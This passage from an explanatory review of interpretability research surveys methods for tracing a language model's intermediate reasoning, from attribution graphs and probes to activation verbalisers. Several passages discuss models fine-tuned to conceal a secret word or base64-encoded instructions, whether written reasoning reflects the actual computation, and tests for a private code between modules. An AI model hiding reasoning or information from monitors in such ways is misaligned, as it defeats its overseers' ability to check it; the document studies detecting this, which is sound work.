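Some of the failures come from reconstruction error. For the 18-layer model, the average error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 features active per token, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes above the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

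Features with more influence on another feature in the graph tended to have a larger relative effect when suppressed in the real model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But errors also build up across layers. When the team compared whole patterns of change, the corrected replacement and the original agreed reasonably well one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) and much less well many layers later. This makes longer chains of reasoning harder to trace, because they need more layers.

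Fixing the attention weights causes a different problem, because the graph then omits any inference the model makes in choosing where to attend. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came just before it. Similarly, when Haiku picks "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to a feature marking the correct option, without showing how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

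A cross-layer transcoder can leave out an intermediate step. Its features can write to every later layer, so an early feature can directly supply a result that the original model computes in two steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a small logical network whose steps the researchers knew in advance. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps, and common penalties on active features encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models.

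Ameisen and colleagues had seen something similar with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read but hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. For Dallas, this bias makes the route through "Texas" more trustworthy than the shortcut, because a method that tends to shorten chains of steps is unlikely to produce a false "Texas" step but could easily exaggerate the shortcut.

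Other researchers can now check such results on open models. According to Neuronpedia, groups including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the work. The free software package *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, builds a graph for any supported model with trained transcoders, and users can test the graph by changing features.

### Looking for the step in the weights

Like ordinary probing, circuit probing starts from a guess about an intermediate variable, but it searches for the weights that compute that variable. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) took one attention or MLP block and examples labelled with that variable's value. They kept the weights fixed and trained a mask that switches off some of the block's neurons. The training favours small sets of neurons whose combined output is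 similar for examples with the same label and different for the rest. To test the result, they stored one output per label and classified new examples by the nearest stored output. They then deleted the selected neurons from the full model.

One small transformer learned to compute a² + b, with numbers wrapping round at 113. This calculation requires a² but not b². A linear probe read both with 100% accuracy, because the model represents each of the 113 inputs differently and a probe can learn to attach any label to each. Circuit probing scored only 54.9% on b². Neurons that only distinguished the inputs would score about 50%, because two numbers usually share each square and the test stores only one of them as an example.

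The linear probe also read a² perfectly from very early in training. With circuit probing, accuracy on a² rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, about when the model's performance on new sums began to climb steeply. This is unusually good evidence that the model, not the probe, computed a².

The deletions were less informative. Removing the neurons selected for b² also ruined the model's performance, even though those neurons didn't compute b². A deletion can therefore support the hypothesis only if the selected neurons have already passed the classification test.

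On real language, the method found neurons in GPT-2 Small's layer 6 attention block that track whether a subject is singular or plural. Deleting them made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while deleting random sets of the same size didn't. But the team failed to find a circuit for the same task in GPT-2 Medium. They say that such a failure can't show that a computation is absent. They also can't replace one value with another, because they don't know how several circuits in a block combine, so the order of the steps remains untested.

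#### Splitting a matrix into operations

Parameter decomposition doesn't require a guess about the intermediate. It takes a model's weights and some ordinary text, and splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes an activation's component along v and outputs u scaled by that amount. If v represented "spider" and u represented "has eight legs", the piece would be an inference step in its simplest form. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can in principle separate operations on overlapping features.

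A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the training adds three conditions. The pieces have to sum to the original weights, as few as possible should matter for any one input, and removing any combination of the rest should leave the output unchanged. Suppose two pieces write +5 and −5 along the same direction. Removing both has no effect, so a test that only removed them together would classify both as unnecessary, even though removing just one shifts the activation by 5.

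*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tested random combinations of partial removals. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues instead searched for the combinations that did the most damage and trained the pieces to withstand them. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, whereas earlier work with the random version had decomposed at most a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

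Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. In the attention layers, they typically spanned several heads, and one pair worked together to detect "it" with a linking verb such as "is". The method can therefore describe how a model computes where to attend, which attribution graphs leave out. The team also used their findings to edit by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. The edit had predictable effects, which is a good sign that they understood that part, though they call it a proof of concept.

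*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids decomposition by studying models trained so that most of their weights are zero. Researchers can then interpret the remaining weights one at a time. The paper confirms that this doesn't work for ordinary, dense models. The method therefore requires training a new model, and making the weights sparser reduces some of the model's capability.

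### Fitting an operator between two places

Schiffman's method, Algorithmic Core Extraction, looks for a small subspace that carries a task and then fits a simple rule for how its contents change. It needs the activations at one place for many prompts, and the gradients of a task-related output, such as the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". The method multiplies the two:

M = HJᵀ

Each row of H is one prompt's activation minus the average, and each row of J is a gradient. A direction contributes to M only if the activations vary along it and the output responds to it, whereas a probe depends only on the activations. The strongest patterns in M define the "core". Schiffman checks that keeping only the core preserves performance and removing it reduces performance to near chance.

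A core can pass both tests while containing directions that the model doesn't use. In the earlier example with two noisy copies of a value, the later layers use only x2, and the formula gives a core along (1, 1.25). If the activation is (1, 1), keeping only the core leaves about (0.88, 1.10), so the output stays near 1. Removing the core leaves about (0.12, −0.10), so the output falls to about 0. The core passes both tests, yet 39% of its squared length lies along x1, which the formula includes because x1 is correlated with x2.

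The most relevant results concern the sentence about Mary and John, where a core at the final token alone could reverse the model's answer, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact. Schiffman therefore extracted cores at two places, the repeated name and the final token, in six models from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The smallest pairs of cores whose removal brought performance near chance had 16 to 143 dimensions in total. Smaller pairs, with 6 to 51 dimensions, were enough to perform the task, so the models hold more copies of the information than the task requires.

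Training can produce this kind of redundancy. Schiffman trained small transformers on modular addition and kept applying weight decay, a penalty on large weights, long after they had learned the task. Their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, although the number of dimensions needed for the task stayed stable. The penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so spreading a computation over several copies incurs a smaller penalty than concentrating it in one.

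To study how the two places connect, Schiffman fitted a matrix A that predicts the later core's state from the earlier one:

later state ≈ later average + A × (earlier state − earlier average)

Schiffman fitted the matrix A using only ordinary runs, then swapped the contents of the core at the repeated name. A predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change at the final token. Another matrix, fitted to shuffled pairs, predicted almost none of it. A matrix from one model, translated into another model's coordinates, predicted 60% of the second model's response on average, compared with 77% for the second model's own matrix.

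This is a more direct test of whether one state leads to the next than any of the subspace swaps in models of this size. But A summarizes everything that happens between the two places in a single matrix, so it predicts the later state without explaining how the layers produce it. The step may also involve little inference, because the state at the repeated name already predicts the right answer almost perfectly. The later layers might mostly carry that answer to the end of the sentence. A sharper test would use a question like the one about Dallas, where the later state has to contain something new.

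### Why the weights are hard to read directly

A simpler method would be to multiply the model's own matrices together. If one unit writes a vector u to the residual stream and a later unit reads along v, then u·v gives the strength of the direct connection between them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) computed these "virtual weights" for a one-layer transformer. Its 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs.

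The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It exists because thousands of units share a stream of 256 dimensions, so their directions overlap.

Some of these chance overlaps are large. If each of the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary had a random direction, the one closest to a given direction would typically have a dot product with it of about 0.23, nearly four times the usual size. Training puts little pressure on an accidental connection if other paths outweigh it, as they do for "utions". Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights.

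The researchers measured how much each weight affects the output on real text, and whether it lowers or raises the model's loss. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. That still left about 50 million weights in a one-layer model. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample lowered the loss on average, so a better filter won't make the list short enough for a person to read. The researchers suspect that they need different units that would express the same computation with far fewer connections.

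So a strong weight from "spider" to "eight" wouldn't show that the model ever uses that connection for inference. Attribution graphs avoid much of this problem by including only features that are active on the prompt, but each graph therefore covers only one prompt.

#### The reply from neurons

Goodfire's researchers think the model's own neurons are good enough units for tracing. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron they studied and which later ones used its output. When they grouped these traces by function, they found that most neurons had one role or one that mattered far more than any other. They did this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is about 12,000 times the size of the one-layer transformer.

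This removes the need for a learned substitute such as a transcoder, which might skip a step. But the raw weights can still be misleading. The weight between "IN" and "utions" was, even though both are tokens, whose meaning nobody has to work out. Tigges and colleagues protect against interference by tracing neurons on text where those neurons are active.

Their descriptions are also better for single neurons than for chains. A language model given a neuron's written description could simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from deleting that neuron. If three neurons in a row each kept 73% of their effect, only 39% would remain after the third.

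Ameisen and colleagues, however, found that transcoder features did substantially better on all their measures than neurons whose weak activations they had removed. The two studies used different models and judged interpretability differently, so they don't settle which units are best for tracing an inference.

### At the size of current models

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What comes out | Largest model in these studies |
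|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | trained transcoders and one prompt | a map of contributions to the answer | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Circuit probing | labels for a guessed intermediate | the neurons in one block that compute it | GPT-2 Medium |
| Parameter decomposition | the weights and ordinary text | simple operations that sum to the weights | 67 million parameters |
| Algorithmic core extraction | matched prompts and a score for the answer | tested subspaces and a map between them | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
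| Neuron tracing | the model and ordinary text | the roles of individual neurons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |

None of these is a frontier model of late 2026. Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight model when it came out in October 2024, and its graphs took a long time to interpret. Reconstruction error was also higher on Haiku than on the 18-layer model, which suggests that larger models will need much larger transcoders.

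Attribution graphs are still the best of these methods for finding an unwritten step that nobody has proposed, provided the researcher then tests the step in the model itself. Core extraction suits cases where the researcher already has a question with a clear right answer and can write hundreds of matched prompts. A developer could use it to show that a state in one place controls a state in another, but not to search for unexpected reasoning, because it requires a precise hypothesis.

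Circuit probing and parameter decomposition come closer to describing the operation itself, but only in models at least ninety times smaller than the Qwen models in the table. Their results show that individual steps can be found in weights. It is not known whether a 30-layer chain in a large model would split into equally readable pieces, and there is reason to doubt it because a single layer has tens of millions of useful connections.

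## Can a probe follow inference as it unfolds?

Dynamic probing tests whether a probe's readings change as the reasoning requires. Researchers read the same quantity at successive tokens, layers or loops (repeated passes through the same layers) and compare the readings with a sequence they worked out in advance. They can do this without tracing every connection behind an answer, which nobody can yet do in a large model.

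A single accuracy figure can hide a probe's failures at the steps that matter. Suppose a probe tracks which character in a story is holding a key, and the key changes hands at one token in ten. If the probe's readings lag by one token, it is right 90% of the time but wrong at every handover. Comparing its readings with the predicted sequence reveals the lag.

A researcher can use the same probe everywhere or train a separate one for each place. A shared probe is a stricter test, because it only works if the model keeps the value in the same form throughout. Separate probes can follow a value whose form changes, but each may do part of the computation itself.

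### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

The best predictions come from artificial data, where the correct reading at every token is known. One such source, called Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.90 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits its new state's own token with probability 0.85, or either of the other two with probability 0.075 each. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state, but Bayes' rule fixes how probable each state is. That list of probabilities is the observer's belief:

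new belief in state j ∝ P(token | j) × sum over i of (old belief in i × P(i → j))

Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the state and sees A, then B:

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After seeing A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Allowing for a move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the chance of B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| After seeing B (divided by the total, 0.163) | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

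Reversing the order of the tokens would have swapped the first two probabilities. A probe that detected only how often each token had appeared couldn't reproduce that difference.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict Mess3's next token. Each belief is a point in a triangle with one corner per state, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream reproduced the fractal, even when it was fitted to 20% of the data and tested on the rest. When the team shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also became sharper during training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it.

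A second source repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR, like Ann's toss, Bob's toss and the resulting state of the light. An observer also has to work out where in the cycle the text began, which gives 36 distinct beliefs. Many of them predict the same next token but different later ones. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31), so the model had kept information useful only for later predictions. No single layer contained the whole pattern, so a static probe at one layer would have missed it. The linear map recovered the pattern only when given the activations from every layer, which also gave the map more material to combine by itself.

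#### A correct sequence without a chain

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the model carries out Bayesian updates. A correct sequence of beliefs makes static correlates and simple token counts unlikely explanations, but it doesn't show that the model computed each belief from the one before.

The beliefs read after the last layer can't form such a chain. Attention in each layer reads only what earlier layers have produced, so the final activation at the fifth token never reaches the sixth, and deleting it would leave the belief read there unchanged. The network must work out each belief from information in its lower layers, and with only four layers it can't make eight updates one after another. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes attention as moving information around the triangle of beliefs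 to build up the pattern within the architecture's constraints.

The final belief could still determine the model's prediction at the same token. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on Shai and colleagues' network. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered the belief with a mean squared error of only 0.000095, but changing the activation along the probe's directions barely affected the output. The probe's plane was nearly perpendicular (89.8°) to the one that Distributed Alignment Search found by optimising swaps of activations between inputs.

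Because least squares divides covariance by variance, it can give a huge weight to a direction along which the activations hardly vary. Ridge regression prevents this by penalising large weights. The ridge probe's reading error was about 40 times larger, but interventions along its directions came about 110 times closer to the correct output. (The team chose the strength of the penalty using the intervention test itself, so that success was partly built in.)

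This experiment shows that the network uses a belief to predict the next token, but it can't show that the network uses one belief to form the next. The team intervened after the last layer, when the only step left is the comparison with the vocabulary. A better test would change the belief in a middle layer at one token and check whether the readings at later tokens shift as Bayes' rule predicts.

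*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) moves towards such a standard with a benchmark in which the researchers know the hidden process exactly. A proposed set of states must reproduce the transitions between states on new data, and intervening on a state must have the effect expected of that state. The benchmark also compares the results with those from an untrained transformer.

It is less clear how far belief geometry extends to ordinary language, where nobody knows the hidden process. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) studies an intermediate case, in which a language model wrote ordinary-looking text while the researcher steered it along a sequence of hidden states. Transformers trained on the text learned the expected geometry, but it wasn't the dominant pattern in the activations, so a researcher who didn't know about the planted states could easily have overlooked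 it.

### Beliefs along a curve

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied an existing language model, Llama 3.2. They gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, and after about 100 numbers its predictions matched the curve's mean and standard deviation. Activations for different means lay along a smooth, curved path. Linear probes could distinguish nine means between 300 and 700 with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained on two neighbouring means worked only for means close to them, so no single direction could track the mean across the whole range.

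The team then changed the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions quickly approached 700, while their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. An observer who assumed that the source never changed would average all the numbers. After 100 new ones, that observer would estimate the mean at

(1,000 × 300 + 100 × 700) / 1,100 ≈ 336

The model reacted far too fast by this standard, but an observer who allowed for sudden changes would also react quickly. The model adapted even faster after several switches. A mismatch with a predicted trajectory can therefore result from the researcher's wrong assumption about how the model reasons, rather than from bad reasoning by the model.

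When Sarfati and colleagues moved last-layer activations for a mean of 300 halfway along a straight line towards those for 700, the predictions centred on 500 but had far too large a spread. Moving the activations along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100. They conclude that the straight line leaves the region the model normally uses. The halfway point might also represent uncertainty between the two means, since even odds on 300 and 700 give a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. Either way, an intervention meant to change only the mean also changed the spread. Like Emneby and colleagues' test, these interventions show how a belief affects the next prediction, but not how the model revises that belief.

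### Before or during the written reasoning?

When a model writes out its reasoning, dynamic probing can help show whether it computes the answer as it writes or already has it. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", which the model answered by writing B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every variable, layer and token position on 10,000 problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes could read B with 99.7% accuracy before the model began writing, but A with only 54.7%. They concluded that models solve single steps in advance and longer calculations while writing.

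The published version of the study, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), reversed the first half of that conclusion. It tested the probes only on sums that weren't in their training data, and accuracy before the model started writing fell to 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result, so 10,000 training problems would include each of them about 90 times. The original probes could have learned that activations for "2 + 3" go with the label 5, even if the model hadn't added the numbers. The 50.5% for B is still well above the 10% expected from picking a digit at random, so the model may have done some of the arithmetic early.

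As the model wrote, the probes' accuracy on both variables rose to almost 100%, but only a few tokens before each value appeared, so the probes may have been detecting the next word rather than a settled conclusion. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports a similarly late rise in Qwen3.5-4B. A probe's accuracy on the final answer was 18% (about chance) sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the model's conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the answer appeared, accuracy was back to 39%. The pattern isn't universal. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about general-knowledge questions, a probe that could draw on all the reasoning so far identified the final answer more accurately than it identified the next answer the model would mention.

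Kudo and colleagues also patched activations from one problem into another. In the 2024 version, they replaced the activations from which the probes could read B before the model began writing. The model's answer always changed as predicted when it then wrote its own working, but never when they forced it to keep the original working. The early activations therefore affected the answer only through the written steps. But the patch also replaced information about the digits in the sum, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had already added them.

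In the 2026 version, the researchers used fixed working in every test. Patching the written equations often changed the answer, while patching the original problem had little effect. They conclude that the written reasoning faithfully reflects the computation. This is good evidence that the model relies on its working when the working is present, but if the text already contains "A = 1 + 5", the model has little need to return to the problem. The test can't rule out that the model would use an earlier result if the working were missing.

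Results differ on other tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that probes could identify the final answer to easier questions near the start of the written reasoning, long before the text revealed it. On harder questions, the probes improved at about the same rate as a monitor reading the text. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether models would call an outside tool, sometimes before the models had written any reasoning tokens. Steering along the probe's direction reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. Models thus seem to settle easy answers and simple choices early, and to use writing for calculations they can't complete in one pass.

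#### Following the kind of step

A probe can also track what kind of reasoning the model is doing. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, had GPT-5 label passages of written mathematical reasoning with eight operations, such as recalling a formula, deducing a conclusion and doing arithmetic. Its labels matched the human majority on 64 of 84 passages. In Qwen3-8B, linear probes distinguished the operations with an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for a classifier using the passage's words and 0.718 for one using only its position in the reasoning. However, the word-based classifier apparently saw only the passage itself, whereas the activations also reflect all the earlier text.

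The signal for a step's operation depends partly on that earlier text, since it weakened when the researchers blocked attention from the step's first token to the 30 tokens before it. But the operation was almost as readable when the step was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.955 for passages containing factual errors and 0.971 for comparable passages without them. A probe could therefore detect a normal sequence of recall, deduction and arithmetic in an argument whose conclusions don't follow.

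### Losing count

Some states depend on a whole history of events. A 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B used about 4,000 simulated sessions on a website where three failed logins lock the account permanently and logging out resets the count. The transcripts never gave the account's state, and the third failure produced the same error message as the first two, so the only way to tell that an account was locked was to count the failures.

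A linear probe identified which of six states the session was in with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that used only the transcript's words. In cases where the same events in a different order could lead to a different state, the probe scored 80.8%, while no method that ignored order could exceed 60.4%. These results suggest that the model's activations reflect the order of events, not just how often each occurred.

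Despite its overall score, the probe could not reliably distinguish two failures from a locked account. Among the order-dependent cases, it separated them only 50.8% of the time, and no layer did meaningfully better than chance. It recognised "two failures" 82% of the time immediately after a failed login, but only 10% of the time after five to eight uneventful turns, when it usually chose "locked" instead. The probe may have learned this drift from its training data rather than detected a change in the model's estimate. Since a locked account stays locked, a long gap after a failed login makes that state more likely.

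The experimenter used a split-half test to check whether the errors came from the model or the probe. If the model holds a definite but wrong count, two new probes trained on separate halves of the data should both give that count. If it holds no count, their outputs would be guesses and should often differ. On the cases that the original probe got wrong, the new probes agreed only 34% of the time, even though the original had been 79% to 93% confident. This suggests that the model had no stable wrong count for a linear probe to find.

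Agreement would have been harder to interpret, because both probes could have learned the same misleading pattern from their halves of the data. The disagreement doesn't show that the model can't count to three, because the model only read the transcripts and never had to act on the state. A transformer can attend back to all three failures when a question requires it, so it doesn't need to keep a running total. Similarly, numbers appeared in the J-lens when researchers asked for a line's length, but not when the model was only continuing the text. A fairer test would probe the model when it has to decide whether another login is allowed.

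### Reasoning in loops

A looped language model passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. This lets it do more computation without generating extra tokens, and researchers can probe the activations after each loop.

Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many of these models each layer approaches its own fixed point, a state that further loops don't change. Each loop also tends to repeat the stages that an ordinary model goes through once. A probe should compare the same layer across loops, because comparing different layers would mix up progress with this repeating cycle. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) follows eight models in this way and measures when their states settle and in which loop they reach the answer. It uses the models' own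 outputs instead of trained probes.

A probe reading that settles doesn't show that the reasoning has finished, because every reading becomes steady once the activations do. Testing whether readings take more loops to settle on questions with more steps would be more informative.

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, looked for early signs of an answer in a looped model with 30 million parameters. Each question required following a chain of relations through an invented world, and there were 40 possible answers. Lam-Muir used a linear probe to look for the correct answer to questions that the model still got wrong. For questions in English-like sentences, the probe scored 5.6%, compared with 2.5% for an untrained model and 4.8% for a baseline based on how common each answer was. For questions in arbitrary symbols, it scored 10.2%, compared with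 4.6% for both the untrained model and the baseline. The signal was clearer for the symbols but weak in both cases.

Lam-Muir also wanted to track this signal during training. The model's behaviour suggested that something might be developing before it showed in the answers. The model took 13,055 passes through the training data to learn three-step questions in sentences, and in that time it never got more than 3 of 40 four-step questions right. It then learned four-step questions in 8 passes. But each question left the test set as soon as the model could answer it. If the questions with the strongest signals left first, the average could fall even while the signal grew stronger in every remaining question. No sufficiently varied set of questions lasted through even two consecutive checkpoints, so Lam-Muir reported that the experiment couldn't measure how the signal changed during training.

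Probes on looped models also need to be compared with simple baselines. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used probes across loops to predict, before the model answered, whether its answer would be correct. On 1,164 harder questions, the model's confidence in its next token and some basic facts about the question predicted this equally well. Adding the activations improved the score by about 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

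### What does the model learn from next?

Researchers can test whether a model uses a state when it learns something new, instead of just reading the state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this an inductive-bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They train copies of a model on many small, artificial datasets whose answers depend only on a proposed state, then examine how the copies generalise.

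Suppose a model has learned to predict legal moves along a line of five positions. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. Vafa and colleagues randomly assign each position a label of 0 or 1 and train the model on a few labelled sequences. If the model generalises by position, it should give those two sequences the same label under every random assignment. It should also give different labels reasonably often to sequences that end at different positions. The researchers score the two properties separately because a model that gave every sequence the same label would pass the first test but fail the second.

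On this task, a transformer always ranked a legal move as most likely, but it scored only 0.48 for treating equivalent sequences alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the board game Othello, an untrained transformer scored about 0.70 on the first measure and 0.84 on the second. One trained to predict moves scored about the same on the first but only 0.62 on the second. The models seemed to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, even its wrong boards often had the right set of legal moves.

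The team also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). But when they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between samples of solar systems. A model can evidently produce an accurate trajectory without generalising from the quantities physicists would use to explain it.

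This is compatible with Shai and colleagues' finding that a transformer distinguished beliefs with the same next-token prediction, because they tested what a probe could read, while Vafa and colleagues tested what new learning builds on. A model may represent the full Othello board without using it for a new task. Because training changes the weights, a model could also use the board to choose its moves and still learn the new task through a shortcut that ignores it. So a model that doesn't use the board for the new task may still have used it to choose moves.

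## Can another language model read out the inference?

Every probe so far has needed a researcher to decide in advance what to look for, such as the animal in a sentence or the pieces on an Othello board. A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations, or answer questions about them, in words. It might report "spider" even if the word appears nowhere in the text and no researcher has suggested it. But the verbaliser could also work out which animal spins webs, so its report doesn't establish that the other model made the inference.

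### Asking questions about activations

In 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations. Earlier methods such as Patchscopes inserted an activation into a language model that had not been trained to read activations. Pan and colleagues trained a model, the verbaliser, to read them. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a commercial language model writes a question and answer about some attribute, such as a persona, and a "control prompt" that gives the subject model (the one under study) that attribute. The verbaliser then learns to produce the answer from the question and the subject model's activations.

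Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training. They combined the LatentQA data with yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the verbaliser, or oracle, predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it receives. Each activation v enters the oracle at a placeholder token, after the second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at that token, and ‖h‖ is its length. The formula scales every added vector to the length of h, whichever layer v came from.

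One test used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, before fine-tuning, so it can't have learned the word in training. But the fine-tuned models had memorised the word rather than inferred it.

Another experiment came closer to testing inference. The subject had learned to follow instructions without revealing them, and it received them in base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. The oracle scored 59% at recovering the instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. However, base64 has no secret key, so the oracle could in principle have recovered the encoded text and decoded it itself.

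### From activation to text and back

Training a verbaliser on questions requires examples whose answers somebody already knows. Natural Language Autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't need them. They judge a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it, which Anthropic calls a round trip. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two modules, both of which start as copies of the subject model:

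- The *activation verbaliser* reads a single activation, inserted into a fixed prompt in place of one token's embedding, and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
- The *activation reconstructor* has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned matrix and constant vector turn its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

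The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

It is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the mean, and 1 if it is always exactly right.

The verbaliser writes nonsense at first, so the team first fine-tunes both modules on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of various texts. This brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the better ones more likely. A penalty limits how far its writing drifts from where it started. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the activation from the text. The finished autoencoders reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

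This reward doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so the modules could have developed a private code. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the points in the descriptions, paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Which model thought of the spider?

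Suppose that at layer 5, attention has brought "animal" and "spins" to the position of "webs", but the subject model hasn't yet identified the animal. By layer 20, it has. A verbaliser that reads the layer 20 activation and writes "a question about a spider" is right. But it might write the same thing from the layer 5 activation, because it is also a language model and can solve an easy riddle itself. That description would be wrong about the subject's computation at layer 5, even though the sentence is about a spider. So the word "spider" in the verbaliser's description of layer 20 doesn't show which of the two models identified the animal.

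Verbalisers have the same problem as expressive probes, and it is worse because they also have a language model's general knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested how much verbalisers depend on the subject model, using questions about six kinds of fact, such as which currency a country uses. A verbaliser trained on LatentQA data read activations from Llama 3.1 8B and answered 64% correctly on average. The same Llama model, given the prompt as text and no activations, also scored 64%. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, and Llama's answers based on the reconstructed prompts again averaged 64%. The verbaliser could therefore have done equally well by recovering the prompt and answering the question itself, and the benchmark can't show whether it did.

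They therefore fine-tuned subject models on facts the verbaliser hadn't seen, about invented people. The verbaliser identified the country of origin 72% of the time when the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by the people's names, but 3% of the time when the team shuffled the facts. Even when it read the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched those facts.

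In a more damaging reverse test, the team taught the verbaliser, but not the subject, invented facts about people, then had it read the subject's activations for those people's names. The verbaliser gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each kind had at most ten possible answers, but even the guesses must have come from the verbaliser because the answers were invented.

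Activation Oracles did better on a similar test with shuffled facts. Their accuracy was about 14% on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. A given fact was often true of only three to five of the 100 people, so guessing would score about 3% to 5%. The oracles had no training on these people either, so this is good evidence that verbalisers can extract something beyond the prompt. But the test used stored facts, which the subject model could recall without combining any premises.

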